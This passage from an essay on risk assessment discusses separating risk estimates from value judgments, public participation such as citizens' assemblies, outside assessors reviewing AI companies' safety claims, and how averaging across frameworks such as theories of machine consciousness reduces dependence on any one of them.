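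The council didn't think the distinction would make assessment purely factual, because assessors have to make assumptions when they lack evidence, such as whether a chemical that causes tumours in rats will also cause them in people. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for these assumptions in advance, so that assessors couldn't choose a different one for each chemical. The assumptions could still reflect someone's values, but they would be consistent and public.

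*Understanding Risk*, a second report from the council, argued in 1996 that a technically excellent assessment is useless if it answers a question that nobody affected by the decision asked. Affected people should therefore help define the problem before the analysis begins, and analysis and discussion should alternate after that. In the coal industry, owners and miners would discuss which deaths to count, and what to divide them by, before the statisticians started work.

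Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, similarly propose separating the evaluation of particular AI risks from the politics of risk. They suggest that both sides place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. Human extinction from runaway AI might go under low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination under very high likelihood and lower impact. They could then discuss whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Either side could recognise a risk without committing to act on it, and could act on one risk without ignoring others.

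Sætra and Danaher also give the main objection, that measuring risks as if they were isolated and objective is itself a political act, because it favours some people's concerns over others'. They doubt that people who see talk of extinction as a cover for a sinister agenda would agree to fill in the grid. The objection is stronger for impact than for likelihood, because rating impact means judging how bad each harm is. Assessors therefore shouldn't rate impact by themselves.

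Citizens' assemblies are one way to involve the public. Organisers select people at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. The participants question experts with different views, then discuss the issue and make recommendations. Belgium held an assembly on AI with 60 people in 2024. Assemblies are slow, and organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the experts and briefing papers.

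A much cheaper substitute for asking the public is to have a language model predict their views. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a model list the people who would use or be affected by three AI systems, such as surgeons and patients for a medical one, and then used language models to predict which risks would concern each group. In these predictions, at least two groups disagreed about 20 of 30 risks from fraud detection, 14 of 25 from self-driving cars and 10 of 47 from medical diagnosis.

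No surgeons or patients took part, so these figures show only that the model gives different answers for different roles. Some of the conflicts may also be accidental. Yadav and colleagues reworded each prompt several times and counted a risk for a group only if it appeared in every version that produced any risks. The method could help identify people to invite to an assembly, but it can't replace them.

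### Who decides what is acceptable?

Separating the estimate of a risk from the decision about whether it is acceptable helps less if the same organisation does both. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names some dangers that developers of the most capable models have to assess, including loss of control and help with making biological weapons. But it lets those developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and judge whether their models meet them. Although the EU's AI Office can challenge their reasoning, the company that estimates a risk still decides first whether it is acceptable, and it profits from deciding that it is.

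Outside assessors can take over part of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

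Review by outside assessors should make AI companies' conclusions depend less on the companies' own assumptions. METR had already agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but disagreed about why, which is more useful to the public than another assessment of low risk from the company. Comparing these assessors to bank examiners overstates their power, though, because bank examiners represent a government that can punish or close a bank, while AI companies invite the assessors in and remain free to disagree with them.

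The assessors also have a lot in common. METR works with both companies, and all four organisations are best known for technical work on how models behave or what happens inside them. None specialises in discrimination or working conditions. They may be good at catching a company's mistakes within the framework of AI safety research, but they are less likely to notice harms this framework leaves out.

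### Who chooses the frameworks?

One objection to all these methods is that they only move the dependence on a framework somewhere less visible. Somebody has to choose the 29 teams, the columns of the table, the 13 stances or the members of the assembly, and decide how much each should count. Those choices require a framework. If a committee makes them, someone has to choose the committee, and so on without end.

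A conclusion can depend less on one framework without becoming fully independent of it. A patient who gets a second opinion may choose the second doctor with the same poor judgment that led to the first, but the diagnosis still depends less on one doctor's mistakes.

The arithmetic of averaging shows how this can work. If two people disagree only about how much weight to move from one theory to another, then

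difference between their averages = weight moved × difference between the theories

In the Digital Consciousness Model, the most and least favourable stances are 55 percentage points apart on the 2024 language models. Two people who each accept a different one of these stances therefore disagree by 55 points. If they both use a weighted average of the stances instead, and one moves a tenth of the total weight from the most favourable stance to the least favourable, they disagree by only 5.5 points.

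A decision can depend less on the framework than the estimate does. Suppose someone takes precautions whenever the chance that a machine is conscious exceeds 0.5%. The estimate for the 2024 AI models was at least 2% under all 13 stances, so the precautions are justified whichever stance is right. This still depends on the prior of one in six. Someone who started with a prior of 1% and accepted the statistical model's overall evidence would end up at about 0.43%, just below the threshold.

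Spreading weight across several frameworks does not narrow a disagreement when people put all their weight on one. Someone who is certain that consciousness requires a living body, for example, will give the other stances no weight. The method also fails if there is no limit to how much is at stake on one theory, because even a tiny change in that theory's weight can then reverse the verdict. Adding frameworks doesn't help either if they all share a blind spot, as the analyses of the red cards all did.

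Combining frameworks works worst when the person choosing them wants a particular result. A company could keep adding fairness tests that its model passes until the average looks good. The conclusion would then depend more on the company's choices than a conclusion from a single standard test would, even though it seemed to rest on dozens of independent tests. Setting the list of tests before anyone sees the results makes this harder, and so does letting opponents add to it.

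Neither precaution helps with a framework nobody has thought of yet. Shiller and colleagues considered reserving some weight for an undiscovered theory of consciousness, but decided against it because they didn't know how likely such a theory was to be true or what it would imply about chickens or chatbots.
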